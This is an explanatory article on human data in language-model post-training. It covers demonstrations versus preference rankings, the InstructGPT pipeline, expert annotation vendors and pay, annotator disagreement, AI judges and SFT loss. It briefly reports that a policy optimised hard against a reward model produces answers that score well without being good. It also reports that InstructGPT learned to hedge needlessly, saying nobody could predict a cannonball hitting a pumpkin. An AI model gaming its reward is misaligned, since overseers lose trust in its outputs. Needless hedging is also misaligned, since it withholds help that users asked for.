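# Expert demonstrations and preference rankings in language-model post-training

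## The two kinds of human data in post-training

A developer first trains a large language model on an enormous body of text, most of it from the internet, to predict each token (a word or a piece of a word) from the tokens before it. This stage is called pretraining, and it produces a base model. Post-training is everything the developer does afterwards to turn the base model into an assistant. Much of it has depended on two kinds of paid human work. Annotators write demonstrations, which pair a prompt with an answer written as an example of what the model should say. They also make preference comparisons, which are judgements that one answer to a prompt is better than another. Some annotators are experts, whom the developer chose for credentials or work experience in the field of the task. Others are crowdworkers, recruited without such credentials and usually through a general labour platform.

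### What a base model does with a prompt

A base model continues whatever text it receives, and the most likely continuation of a request is often not an answer. Jan Leike, then head of alignment research at OpenAI, gave an example in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022). A user who asked GPT-3, OpenAI's base model at the time, to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old might get the theories of gravity, relativity and the Big Bang, because the model was predicting a pattern as though the request appeared on "a random webpage". Fortune (2022) reported that the model might also respond to the same request by writing more phrases like it. Web text contains many exam papers and worksheets, and *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) notes that a model trained on lists of questions may well answer a question with more questions.

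*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the OpenAI paper on InstructGPT, gives real examples of GPT-3 failing to follow instructions. When asked in French for a short story about a frog that travels through time to ancient Greece, GPT-3 produced three more story assignments. When asked what a list was for in a piece of code, it produced four multiple-choice options but no answer. The researchers chose the prompts to illustrate this behavior but did not handpick the outputs, and they report that GPT-3 answers the code question about half the time.

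So the base model often has the ability but uses it unreliably. Worked examples help. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) gave base models three question-and-answer pairs before each test question, because they do not dependably follow a bare instruction. Two of the InstructGPT researchers each spent an hour competing to find the opening text that best got GPT-3 to follow instructions. GPT-3 did better with the winning text than without it, but not as well as the models they later trained.

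OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) drew the general conclusion from this that post-training "unlocks" capabilities the base model already had. OpenAI argued that its post-training could teach the model little that was new, because it used less than 2% of the computation and data of pretraining. This argument relies on OpenAI's 2022 proportions and covers only small amounts of training, so it does not show that human-written answers never teach a model new things.

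Post-training can change a model's default behaviour so thoroughly that the old behaviour takes some effort to recover. *AI Brown and AI Koditex* (2025), a project to build collections of machine-written English and Czech, needed models to continue existing texts from their openings. Base models did this when given only the opening, but instruction-tuned models tended to analyse the passage, summarise it or answer questions about it until the researchers explicitly asked for a continuation.

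### A model as a probability distribution

"About half the time" is the natural way to describe a language model's behaviour, because the model does not store one answer per prompt. Given a prompt, it computes a probability for every possible next token. Software draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again. The probability of a whole answer y to a prompt x is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

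π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) × π(y₂ | x, y₁) × π(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

Given a prompt, a language model therefore assigns a probability to every possible response, and nearly all of these probabilities are tiny. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on these methods, uses the reinforcement learning term "policy" for a language model viewed this way. On the code question, GPT-3's policy put about half its probability on answers and the rest on text that did not answer the question. Post-training changes the policy by moving probability from some responses to others.

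Developers need to measure how far the model has moved, and they use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence to do so. For two distributions P and Q, each outcome has a ratio of its probability under P to its probability under Q. The KL divergence from P to Q is the average logarithm of that ratio over outcomes drawn from P. It is zero when the distributions are identical and grows as they differ more.

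Suppose that the base model answers the code question with probability 0.5, and that after training it answers with probability 0.9. Averaged over the trained model's outputs, the divergence is 0.9 × log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37 with natural logarithms. Averaged over the base model's outputs, it is 0.5 × log(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × log(0.5/0.1), or about 0.51. If training continues until the model always answers, the first divergence rises only to 0.69, but the second becomes infinite because the trained model would never write half of the base model's outputs.

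The direction of the divergence therefore determines which errors a training method penalises. A divergence measured on the trained model's outputs penalises the model for writing text that is rare under the other distribution. A divergence measured on the other distribution's outputs penalises the model for assigning low probability to text that distribution produces.

### One prompt, two records

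Lambert's *Lecture 2*, from a course on the same material, illustrates comparison data with the prompt "Explain why the sky is blue in one sentence." The same prompt can be used to collect either kind of data. An annotator writing a demonstration has to answer it from scratch, while one making a comparison only has to choose between two finished answers.

| | Demonstration | Preference comparison |
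|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Explain why the sky is blue in one sentence. | Explain why the sky is blue in one sentence. |
| Source of the answers | The annotator | The model |
| Text in the record | "Air scatters the blue part of sunlight far more than the red, so blue light reaches us from all over the sky." | Answer A, which names scattering and says which wavelengths scatter more; answer B, which mentions light and the atmosphere and calls it "basically just physics" |
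| What the annotator adds | The whole answer | One mark: A is better than B |

The demonstration includes no bad answer, so nothing in it marks vagueness as a fault. It also includes many choices that do not matter, such as "far more" instead of "much more", and a model that learns by imitation trains on those words along with the physics. The comparison avoids this problem but does not record the reason for the preference. Answer A is both more exact and more formal than answer B, and a single mark cannot separate the two qualities. Separating them requires many comparisons in which exactness and formality do not always go together.

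An annotator can also rank several answers, and a ranking of K answers yields K(K − 1)/2 pairwise comparisons. Four answers give six pairs and nine give thirty-six, so once someone has read the answers, ranking them produces many comparisons for little extra work.

### The InstructGPT procedure

OpenAI combined the two kinds of data in InstructGPT, a set of models built on GPT-3, and the paper's three steps became the pattern that later work followed or departed from. The prompts came partly from the contractors and partly from customers who had tried earlier versions of the models in the Playground, a web page for experimenting with OpenAI's models. Ouyang and colleagues give these numbers of training prompts:

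| Step | Written by contractors | Sent by customers | Total | What people added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Supervised fine-tuning | 11,295 | 1,430 | 12,725 | A written answer |
| 2. Reward model | 6,623 | 26,584 | 33,207 | A ranking of 4 to 9 model outputs |
| 3. Reinforcement learning | 0 | 31,144 | 31,144 | Nothing |

In step one, contractors wrote demonstrations and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them, a method called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Contractors also had to write most of the prompts, because customers seldom sent plain instructions to a model that did not follow them. The data was less varied than its total of nearly 13,000 training items suggests. Many contractors wrote one instruction with several worked examples, and the researchers turned it into multiple training items by changing which examples appeared. The demonstrations were also short, and half of those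 for contractor-written prompts had 18 tokens or fewer.

In step two, the researchers sampled several outputs for each prompt, mostly from models that had been through step one, and a contractor ranked them. The researchers then used the rankings to train a reward model, a separate network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns one number, which is higher for answers the contractors would probably prefer. Each ranking yields many pairwise comparisons, so the reward model trained on roughly ten times as many comparisons as prompts.

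Step three needed no annotators. The SFT model answered new customer prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusted the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely. This is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), although the feedback now reaches the policy only through the reward model. Because the reward model only estimates what people like, a policy optimized hard enough against it will produce answers that score well without being good. The researchers therefore subtracted a penalty based on the KL divergence between the policy and the SFT model, measured on the policy's own outputs. Steps two and three can be repeated with new rankings of the improved model's answers, and a small part of the InstructGPT comparisons came from models already trained with reinforcement learning.

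Post-training took far less compute than pretraining. Ouyang and colleagues report that SFT of the largest model took 4.9 petaflop/s-days and reinforcement learning took 60, compared with 3,640 for pretraining GPT-3. A petaflop/s-day is a day's computing at a thousand trillion operations a second.

### Who the contractors were

OpenAI hired about 40 annotators through the freelancing site Upwork and the data-labelling company Scale AI. It screened them for their ability to do this task rather than for professional expertise. Candidates flagged sensitive text and ranked model outputs, and researchers checked how often the candidates' labels matched their own. Candidates also wrote answers to sensitive prompts, which the researchers graded out of seven, and listed the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to recognise offensive speech.

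The test did not cover knowledge of law, medicine or engineering, and contractors were generally told to skip items that required expertise they lacked. Of the 19 who answered a voluntary survey, about 53% had an undergraduate degree, 37% had a master's degree and none had a doctorate. Because the contractors were educated, well-supervised generalists, the InstructGPT experiment cannot show what expert annotators would have added.

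OpenAI's researchers also influenced the contractors' judgements. They wrote the instructions, settled doubtful cases in a shared chat room and, for the training data, told contractors to put helpfulness to the user ahead of truthfulness and harmlessness. Such guidance can affect how the model answers. InstructGPT, for example, tended to hedge. When asked what happens when someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin, it replied that nobody could accurately predict the result. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that this was partly because they had asked contractors to reward epistemic humility, and the reward model may have learned to favour hedged answers in general.

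Since 2022, models have largely replaced people in writing routine demonstrations like those by InstructGPT's contractors. Lambert describes machine-written answers as the dominant way to build SFT datasets, with people still necessary for tasks that are new or unlike the existing data, and gives healthcare and law as current examples. The work that remains for people disproportionately requires an expert.

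### Why the two can lead to different models

A demonstration supplies the text the model should produce, and a ranking orders texts the model has already produced. According to Lambert, training on demonstrations (SFT) teaches the model the question-and-answer format and often particular sequences of tokens, while preference training contrasts one whole answer with another.

If a model answers a medical question correctly only once in a million attempts, a doctor can write down the right answer, and SFT will raise its probability directly. A doctor who instead ranks nine of the model's outputs will almost certainly see only wrong answers, and can only reward the least bad one. If the model is right one time in five and its other answers are fluent but wrong, nine independent samples will include at least one right answer about 87% of the time. Unlike a demonstration, the ranking then penalizes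 the specific errors this model tends to make.

For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues measured the effect of adding rankings to demonstrations. Their results do not show which kind of data is better, because reinforcement learning started from the SFT model and a penalty kept the new model close to it. The two stages still produced visibly different models. On a test of toxic language, the SFT model was the least toxic of those compared, but the contractors also liked its outputs least. Ouyang and colleagues thought this might be because it wrote very short or degenerate replies.

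The choice between demonstrations and rankings matters more with experts because their time is expensive. In an hour, a cardiologist can write a few answers that the model could not have produced, or judge a larger number of the model's own answers. The question is how much the model's later behavior will depend on that choice.

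## Choosing and hiring the people who write and rank

OpenAI's researchers supervised the InstructGPT contractors themselves. By 2026, a laboratory that wants a cardiologist's judgement commonly buys it from an intermediary, which finds the cardiologist, sets her pay, assigns her tasks and delivers the finished data. The laboratory may never speak to her. The quality of the data depends partly on how the intermediary screens, pays and manages people, and partly on whether a cardiologist's judgement differs from that of a careful person without her training.

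### The intermediaries

Three 19-year-olds founded Mercor in 2023 as a recruitment platform that used AI interviews to match overseas engineers with technology companies. It changed its business because so many AI developers asked it for professionals who could produce training data. By 2025 it was valued at $10 billion, and its customers have included OpenAI and Anthropic. Josh Dzieza reported this history for The Verge and New York Magazine, and 科技迷M (2026) published his report in Chinese as *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己*.

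Scale AI, which supplied some of the InstructGPT contractors, now runs a platform called Outlier that recruits professionals. Infobae's *Las plataformas que entrenan IA contratan a médicos y abogados* (2026) reports that companies that once sent labelling work to countries with cheap labour now recruit doctors, lawyers and people with doctorates. The article summarises a November 2026 essay in Rest of World by Julián Posada, a Yale researcher who spent six years interviewing data workers, most of them in Venezuela. A cardiologist on Outlier designs complex cardiac cases, checks model-written reports and ranks the model's answers.

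Surge AI, DataAnnotation and Micro1 sell similar services, according to Bianet's *Humans in the machine*. Handshake AI places students and graduates as well as established professionals. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports that experts now make up 30% of the participants on Prolific, a British platform for data work.

Dzieza attributes the demand for experts to the limits of training on general ratings. Chatbots trained this way became good at sounding intelligent but remained too unreliable for much real work. Programming was the exception, because a computer can run code and check the result. No such test exists for a financial analysis or an advertisement, so AI companies began paying professionals to define good work in their fields, increasingly through written scoring criteria as well as answers and rankings.

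The people who do this work may not know who it is for. Dzieza describes a writer, given the pseudonym Katya, who had lost content-marketing work to automation. She answered a LinkedIn advertisement from Crossing Hurdles, which referred her to Mercor. Managers there called the buyer only "the client". She joined several hundred people who wrote prompts, ideal answers and detailed lists of what made the answers ideal. Each task took hours, and other workers then reviewed it.

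### Screening

An AI system called Melvin interviewed Katya, speaking through her laptop and asking specific questions about her CV. She received an offer a few weeks later, on condition that she sign a contract, pass a background check and install monitoring software on her computer.

Bianet reports that applicants to these platforms start with a similar video assessment. Software analyses their speech, including filler words and words per minute, as well as the technical depth of their answers. Mercor claims to accept only 1% to 2% of applicants, but that rate depends on how many people apply as well as how high the standard is. On Reddit, Bianet found applicants with doctorates who could see no pattern in who was accepted.

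An interview can show that a candidate knows some cardiology, but it is weaker evidence that she will rank two answers the way the laboratory needs, or do so consistently over hundreds of items. OpenAI measured this more directly by giving its InstructGPT candidates a ranking test.

### Advertised pay and received pay

Most reported pay figures are the top of an advertised range. The highest come from an October 2026 Bloomberg report, relayed by PYMNTS. EconoTimes' *AI Training Listings Offer Civil Rights Attorneys Up to $400 an Hour* (2026) specifies that $400 is the maximum in a listing. Outsource Accelerator takes its Mercor figures from the Wall Street Journal, and the Outlier rates come from Posada. One figure comes from a buyer. In *Multimodal RewardBench*, Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad (2025) state what they offered experts at Surge AI for a research project at Meta.

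| Work | Dollars per hour | Kind of figure | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil rights attorney | up to 400 | Advertised | Bloomberg, through PYMNTS |
| Expert annotator, Surge AI | 250 | Offered by the buyer | Yasunaga and colleagues |
| Dermatologist, Mercor | 250 | Described as earnings | Wall Street Journal, through Outsource Accelerator |
| US physician, Outlier | up to 180 | Advertised | Posada, through Infobae |
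| Condensed matter physicist | 170 | Advertised | Bloomberg, through PYMNTS |
| Poet, Mercor | 150 | Described as earnings | Wall Street Journal, through Outsource Accelerator |
| Software engineer | up to 120 | Advertised | Bloomberg, through PYMNTS |
| Designer labelling videos for Meta | 21, then 16 | Received | Dzieza, through Infobae |
| Swahili work in Tanzania, Outlier | up to 12.50 | Advertised | Posada, through Infobae |
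| Tagalog work in the Philippines, Outlier | up to 7.50 | Advertised | Posada, through Infobae |

Actual earnings look much lower on average. Mercor says it pays its contractors more than $4 million a day, and The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026), first published in the New York Times, puts the number of contractors at 30,000. That comes to about $133 each per day. This can't be converted to an hourly rate without knowing how many hours they work, but a contractor would earn about that much in a full day at $16 or $17 an hour, or in twenty minutes at the attorney's rate of $400 an hour. Earnings also vary widely between contractors. EconoTimes mentions a radiologist who earned about as much in an hour as another contractor did in a week.

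The table also mixes differences of profession with differences of country. Cook, in *Scale AI platform offers US doctors up to $180 an hour*, describes the physician's rate and the Tagalog rate as pay for the same work. The physician's rate is for a doctor in the United States, while the Tagalog rate is for a language, so the 24-fold gap does not show how much either a medical degree or living in the United States adds to pay.

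Pay rates can fall while the work stays the same. The designer in the table lost her $21 project, and days later the same work reappeared under a different name at $16. This may have been Musen, a Mercor project that employed about 5,000 people. AI Productivity reports that Mercor justified a pay cut on Musen by promising "steadier task volumes" and higher limits on weekly hours.

Contractors also risk not being paid what they have earned. Outlier's terms allow it to hold back pay while it investigates a task, to withhold some or all of the money if it finds a violation, and to close an account "immediately without prior notice for any reason", in Cook's wording. In California, Scale AI and other defendants agreed to pay $12.5 million to settle claims over unpaid wages and expenses, but denied breaking the law. According to Infobae, the judge had given only preliminary approval by 17 November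 2026, and lawyers' fees could take about $4.2 million of the total. Plaintiffs in Texas accuse Mercor of wrongly treating lawyers, doctors and engineers as independent contractors, and of deducting hours before paying them.

### A six-week contract

In *Preference Data*, Lambert describes what laboratories encounter when they buy data from vendors. Vendors can organise only so many qualified people at once, so they favour customers with large budgets or influential names, and a newcomer may have to wait. They often discount the early batches to win a customer. Some have delivered what they promised only after the customer threatened legal or financial action. Contracts often forbid the customer from releasing the data openly.

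The buyer and vendor then agree on dates and on detailed written instructions that cover priorities and difficult cases. Vendors schedule experts in mathematics and programming weeks ahead, so a team can't easily postpone its data collection by a month.

Lambert gives the example of a preference-data contract worth about $500,000, which he considers small. The vendor delivers a batch every week for six weeks. In the first weeks, the vendor and the laboratory look at real labels, narrow down what they want and adjust the method. The laboratory expects to discard a larger share of these early batches because of quality problems. It hopes the new data will visibly improve the model by the fourth or fifth week, with the largest gains in the last weeks.

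The schedule is tight because annotators compare answers from the model in training, or from a recent version of it, and the comparisons lose value as that model changes. A team therefore needs its training code and tests ready before the contract starts. If it cannot train on a batch within days, it cannot tell the vendor what to change, and annotators may spend the final weeks comparing answers from a model the team no longer trusts. Lambert thinks laboratories probably spend millions of dollars on data that never reaches a final model. Demonstrations are less urgent because people write the answers themselves and do not need the latest model.

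If half a million dollars all went to expert annotators at $250 an hour, it would pay for only 2,000 hours, or about eight people working full time for six weeks. At $16 an hour, it would pay for more than 31,000 hours. In 2,000 hours, three experts judging every item at fifteen minutes per judgement would finish fewer than 2,700 items. That number would fall further once the vendor took its share and the laboratory discarded the early batches.

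Laboratories disclose little about any of this for their current models. Lambert calls data collection one of the most opaque parts of RLHF. As of 2026, he knows of no open model whose developer has released both its full human preference data and the methods for collecting it. He also writes that the balance between human and AI judgements in the latest models is unknown. Public details tend to come from research papers. Ouyang and colleagues described their contractors at length in 2022, and Meta reported 14 stages of data collection for its Llama 2 model. Yasunaga and colleagues, also at Meta, named both their vendor and their rate, but their data was for testing reward models, not for training an assistant.

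### Instructions that experts can follow

The Meta project also shows how much instructions matter when annotators are already experts. Yasunaga and colleagues wanted 5,211 pairs of answers to prompts combining text and images, with the better answer in each pair marked. For categories without a reliable answer key, Surge AI recruited people for general topics, mathematics and each of 30 college subjects, and three of them judged each item.

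In pilot rounds the experts often disagreed, and some flagged points that nobody could settle. One asked whether the liquid on a garage floor was water or oil, which the picture did not show. The researchers rewrote the instructions to focus on major errors and omissions. Annotators should now fail "This is a photo of a person" as a detailed caption because it omits nearly everything, even if it contains no error, but they should not fail a caption over the liquid on the garage floor.

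All three experts agreed on 75% of correctness judgements, up from 61%. For comparisons between two answers, the rate of non-disagreement rose from 63% to 75%. Yasunaga and colleagues credit the instructions for both gains.

Higher agreement does not necessarily mean higher accuracy. Part of the gain in agreement probably came from telling people to leave contested points alone, and a laboratory that hires specialists to notice subtle problems could miss some of them as a result. Even with the better instructions, people whose time cost $250 an hour still disagreed on a quarter of the correctness judgements.

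Some of the work in the same project needed experts. For the college-subject questions, the researchers used an answer key to select model answers that ended with the right option, then asked experts whether the reasoning was sound. They threw out 40% of the examples because the experts found flaws in the reasoning. A check against the key would have passed all of them. The researchers did not give crowdworkers the same task, so they cannot say how many of these flaws non-experts would have caught, but someone who knows no accounting would probably be unable to check a page of it.

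### When conditions cut into care

Careful instructions help only if people have time to apply them. Bianet interviewed a communications specialist it calls Victoria. She had settled into a project for a leading AI laboratory when the client sharply cut the time allowed for each task. The platform stopped paying for tasks that ran over. It also tripled the project's workforce, so people had to compete for tasks. Dzieza interviewed more than 30 workers, and according to Infobae, nearly all described the same pattern of rising demands, less time per task and falling pay. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers*, based on more than 50 in-depth interviews with contractors for Outlier and its competitors, also reports that platforms reduced pay for overtime.

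Projects can also end abruptly. Katya had worked for two days when Mercor paused hers, and a few days later a supervisor announced that it was cancelled. Her next project began with an onboarding call on a Sunday evening, 45 minutes after she signed the offer. Her new task was to judge conversations between a chatbot and real users, many of whom seemed to be practising their English in Malaysia and Vietnam. Because she had just lost one project, she worked until she had to sleep. The calibration Lambert describes takes weeks, so workers who change projects this quickly have little chance to benefit from it.

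The working conditions described in these interviews give good reason to expect hurried labels, but the interviews do not show how many labels were wrong or whether later reviewers caught the errors.

A short time limit also tempts annotators to hand the task to a chatbot. The laboratory would then pay an expert's rate for a model's output, and might not notice, since fluent machine text looks much like competent work. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) describe building reward models for Skywork AI. Their annotators could consult AI assistants but were not allowed to rely fully on them. They had to use a search engine for factual claims and make the final judgement themselves.

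### Experts and crowdworkers on the same items

Having experts and crowdworkers label the same answers can show what expert judgement adds. Few datasets make this possible, because most developers collect labels from only one group or discard the record of who gave which label. MultiPref, which Miranda and colleagues released with *Hybrid Preferences* (2024), is an exception, with 10,461 comparisons between answers from six models. Two crowdworkers and two experts, whom the researchers had screened, judged each comparison on a five-point scale.

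Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, reanalysed these labels in a preprint. The two experts disagreed on 50.1% of the items. With only two people in each group, a split leaves no majority, so any rule for settling splits would decide about half the dataset. Jha therefore concentrated on the 2,885 items where the two experts agreed with each other and so did the two crowdworkers. On 9.2% of these, the experts and the crowdworkers chose opposite winners. On another 14.4%, one group chose a winner and the other called a tie.

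Jha argues that 9.2% is a lower bound because items with unanimous groups are easier than average, but this depends on how split groups are counted. If every split group counts as a tie, the rate over the whole dataset is 2.5%, because the same 265 or so items are divided by a larger total. Other tie-breaking rules give rates of up to 29.8%.

A bigger problem with attributing Jha's 9.2% to expertise is that ordinary human error could produce a figure that large even if experts and crowdworkers did not differ. Suppose all four people independently picked the better answer 80% of the time and never called a tie. Both pairs would then be unanimous on 46% of the items, and on 11% of those items the pairs would pick opposite winners. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need more people in each group, so that they could compare one pair of crowdworkers with another.

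Jha's other dataset somewhat supports the less flattering explanation. In MT-Bench, a set of test conversations for chatbots, the researchers who built the benchmark and the experts they recruited labelled some of the same items. On the 246 items where each group was unanimous, the two groups chose opposite winners 8.5% of the time. Both groups were well qualified, yet they chose opposite winners about as often as MultiPref's experts and crowdworkers did. The tasks differ, so the comparison is only suggestive.

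Expertise may still be useful, because MultiPref measures only agreement. An expert who correctly disagrees with two crowdworkers adds to the 9.2% just as an expert who makes a mistake does. Deciding which group was right requires an independent check on the answers, which a preference dataset does not include.

### Why training is more sensitive than a leaderboard

Despite this disagreement, Jha found that experts and crowdworkers ranked the six models in the same order. A leaderboard averages each model's results over thousands of comparisons, so disagreements that favor a model largely cancel those that count against it.

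The result is less reassuring than it sounds, because changing the group of annotators shifted the models' win rates by between −2.1 and +2.8 percentage points, and two neighbouring models were only 0.8 points apart. Jha estimates that those two had a 38% chance of swapping places. At least one model changed position in 28% of Jha's resamples of the items. If the shifts stayed the same size and more models shared the same range of scores, the chance that at least one would change position would rise to 86% with ten models and to more than 99.9% with twenty.

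Individual labels matter in training because each one determines which of two answers the reward model is trained to score higher. On about one in eleven of the unanimous MultiPref items, the answer the label favored would depend on whom the developer had hired.

How much harm the reversals would do depends on their pattern. If they are random, they act as noise, which more data helps to overcome because a reward model fits many comparisons at once. But if experts consistently mark down fluent mistakes that crowdworkers do not notice, a reward model trained on crowdworkers' labels would learn to favour those mistakes, and more of the same labels would reinforce this. Jha did not train a reward model and presents the effect on training as a conjecture.

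### Whose judgement an AI judge resembles

Many developers now use a language model to make the comparison. Jha had three open-weight models each compare answers for 2,500 MultiPref items, with every pair shown in both orders. The agreement figures below cover only the items on which the model's verdict was the same in both orders.

| AI judge | Agrees with experts | Agrees with crowdworkers | Reverses its choice when the order changes |
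|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 46.9% | 53.8% | 44.6% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 42.7% | 47.9% | 24.5% |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 43.2% | 46.9% | 23.7% |

All three AI judges were closer to the crowdworkers, by about 4 to 7 percentage points. The rate at which an AI judge "agrees with humans" therefore depends partly on which humans the developer hired. Jha suggests that the judges may have learned from crowdworkers' preferences during post-training, but could not find out what data they were trained on. Jha had earlier proposed that noise in the labels was hiding a larger effect, but withdrew this explanation because it predicted that the more consistent judges would lean further towards the crowdworkers, and they leaned less.

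This bias is small compared with the judges' other weaknesses. The first Qwen model changed its verdict on nearly half the items when the two answers swapped places. In a separate test, Jha changed only the required format of a judge's verdict, and the new verdicts matched the earlier ones on 47.2% of items.

Yasunaga and colleagues found similar limits in stronger models of an earlier generation. On the general-topic pairs where experts had judged both answers correct or both incorrect and then picked a favourite, the best AI judge, GPT-4o, chose the same one 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. These figures are from December 2024 and don't show what current models can do.

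### When AI labels can replace human ones

AI judgements are cheap enough that a developer can collect millions of them, and Lambert notes that many new teams skip human data entirely. In the Skywork project, Liu and colleagues tested what these teams lose by doing so. They assembled 40 million preference pairs, mostly from public datasets whose labels varied in quality, and used people and models together to decide which labels to trust.

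People first checked a small set of pairs under the protocol described above. The researchers then trained a reward model on AI-checked labels and tested it on the human-checked ones. Wherever it failed, they retrieved similar pairs from the larger pool and had several language models label them, using human-labelled pairs as examples. After eight rounds they had about a million pairs. They then applied the same method, with no further human work, to tens of millions more, and kept 26 million.

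Full experiments on a process this long would cost too much, so Liu and colleagues compared methods on its first round only. They measured how much the starting reward model's average benchmark score improved when different checkers cleaned the additional data. Checking by language models alone added 0.1 points, which may be due to chance, while human checking added 2.3. Showing the language models similar examples that people had labelled added 0.9 points over checking by language models alone.

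A further experiment varied what the human annotators had to work with. Those who saw only the conversation and the two answers raised the score from 71.0 to 71.4. With notes on the type of task and on what a good answer would need, they reached 72.1. With the full protocol, including search engines and AI assistants, they reached 74.2. The three groups of data had differed by up to 0.6 points before anyone cleaned them, so the gain from unaided people could be chance too. Most of the benefit of human annotation in this experiment came when people had the means to check an answer. Liu and colleagues did not compare annotators with different credentials, so their result does not show whether experts would have needed less help.

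In *CHEEMS*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) compared human and AI annotators more directly, in Chinese. They trained one reward model on about 38,000 human comparisons and another on about 332,000 comparisons by GPT-4o. On their own benchmark, the human-trained model scored 0.647 and the AI-trained one 0.549, despite having nearly nine times as much data. Human annotators had labelled the benchmark by the same procedure as the human training data, which favours the human-trained model. But that model also scored higher on RewardBench, an English benchmark built by other researchers, by 0.897 to 0.822.

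The AI labels became more useful once people had some influence over them. Wen and colleagues used the human-trained reward model to filter out inconsistent GPT-4o judgements, and training on the remaining labels raised a model's score from 0.549 to 0.632. Combining the filtered AI labels with the human ones gave the best result, 0.657. Both projects used AI judges from 2025 or earlier, and a stronger judge might need less human correction. Both projects' results suggest that a developer can have models do most of the labelling if it first pays people to label a smaller set carefully and uses that set to guide and check the rest.

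## Writing demonstrations and training the model to imitate them

Developers usually begin post-training with demonstrations, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT. The formula that defines supervised fine-tuning (SFT) explains why it works and most of the ways it fails.

### From a prompt to a training example

The developer first collects prompts that resemble what people will ask. Lambert advises starting with tests of the skills the model needs, then gathering new prompts for the skills where it falls behind. For a model that hospital doctors will use, questions written the way doctors type them, with abbreviations and missing details, are more useful than exam questions.

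An annotator then writes the answer, following a guideline. The guideline covers points on which competent people disagree, such as how long an answer should be, when to admit uncertainty and when to refuse. Without guidance on these points, annotators decide them differently and the model learns a mixture of their choices. A second person reviews the answer, as on Katya's project at Mercor, and corrects or rejects it.

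Software then puts the record into a chat template, a fixed layout with markers that identify the developer's background instructions, the user's text and the assistant's text. Another marker ends the assistant's turn, and the model has to learn to produce it because generation stops when it appears. Lambert warns that even a small mismatch between the template and the software that splits text into tokens can break training.

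The model takes the whole conversation as input, but training normally computes the loss only on the assistant's tokens, so the model learns to imitate only the assistant's replies. In a conversation with several turns, the developer can train on every assistant reply or only on the last one. If an early reply contains a mistake that a later reply corrects, training on every reply teaches the mistake as well as the correction.

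The training otherwise resembles pretraining, but with different settings. Lambert says each update typically uses 256 text sequences, compared with 1,024 to 2,048 in pretraining, and the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment, is typically about 30 times lower. Soon after ChatGPT appeared, about 10,000 good human-written examples could produce a leading open model. Datasets have since grown much larger because they include machine-written answers. The dataset for Tülu 3, an open model from 2024, had about 300 million tokens, and the dataset for the reasoning version of its successor, Olmo 3, had about 20 billion.

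### What the loss rewards

Training adjusts the model to reduce a number called the loss. For SFT, the loss on a demonstration is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the demonstrated answer y after the prompt x:

loss = −log π(y | x) = −log π(y₁ | x) − log π(y₂ | x, y₁) − log π(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) − …

With natural logarithms, a token to which the model gave a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss, and one to which it gave 0.01 adds 4.61. The tokens to which the model gave the lowest probabilities therefore have the most influence on training. *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) relates SFT to behaviour cloning, an older method that trains a machine to copy an expert's actions without any score for how good they are.

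Suppose that many annotators could answer the same prompt, and let q(y | x) be the share of them who would write answer y. The average loss over their answers is

−Σ q(y | x) log π(y | x) = −Σ q(y | x) log q(y | x) + Σ q(y | x) log [q(y | x) / π(y | x)]

where each sum runs over all possible answers. The first term on the right measures how varied the annotators' answers are, and no change to the model affects it. The second term is the KL divergence from the annotators to the model. Reducing the loss therefore means reducing this divergence, which reaches zero only when the model gives every answer the same probability as the annotators do. SFT aims to reproduce the whole distribution of answers that annotators write, including the bad ones.

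The loss gives each token of incidental wording the same weight as a token of content. In *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Zhu, An and colleagues (2026) measured the effect on wording in a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model trained to call software tools. They examined points in the demonstrations where the model's prediction of the next word remained uncertain even when it was shown the whole answer, often because another word would also have worked, such as "weight" for "mass". Before SFT, the model gave the demonstrated word an average probability of 10% at these points, and its five most likely alternatives a combined 88%. After SFT, the demonstrated word had 94% and the alternatives 5%. The researchers used prompts from the training set, so part of the change is memorisation, but it shows how much of the training went into word choices that made little difference.

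SFT data contains no answers marked as bad. Jiang and colleagues show how this affects training by rewriting SFT as a form of reinforcement learning in which the model samples an answer and receives a reward only if the answer matches the demonstration exactly. The less likely the model was to produce that answer, the larger the reward. A correct answer in different words receives zero reward, the same as nonsense.

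### One prompt and three answers

Take the prompt "Why is it warmer in summer than in winter?" and suppose that annotators write only three answers:

| Answer | Text | Quality | Share of annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | "In summer your half of the Earth leans towards the Sun, so it gets more direct sunlight and longer days." | Correct and plain | 60% |
| B | "Shine a torch straight down at a table, then at a slant, and the slanted light spreads out and weakens. In summer your half of the Earth leans towards the Sun, so sunlight arrives more steeply, and for more hours a day." | Correct and clearer | 20% |
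| C | "The Earth's orbit is an oval. In summer we reach the point closest to the Sun, so more of its heat gets to us." | Fluent and wrong | 20% |

The ideal result of SFT is a model that gives A 60% of the time, B 20% and C 20%. Its loss on this prompt is 0.95. Models that a user would prefer have a higher loss:

| Model's probabilities for A, B and C | Chance of a correct answer | Average SFT loss |
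|---|---|---|
| 60%, 20%, 20% | 80% | 0.95 |
| 74%, 25%, 1% | 99% | 1.38 |
| 20%, 60%, 20% | 80% | 1.39 |
| 19%, 80%, 1% | 99% | 1.96 |

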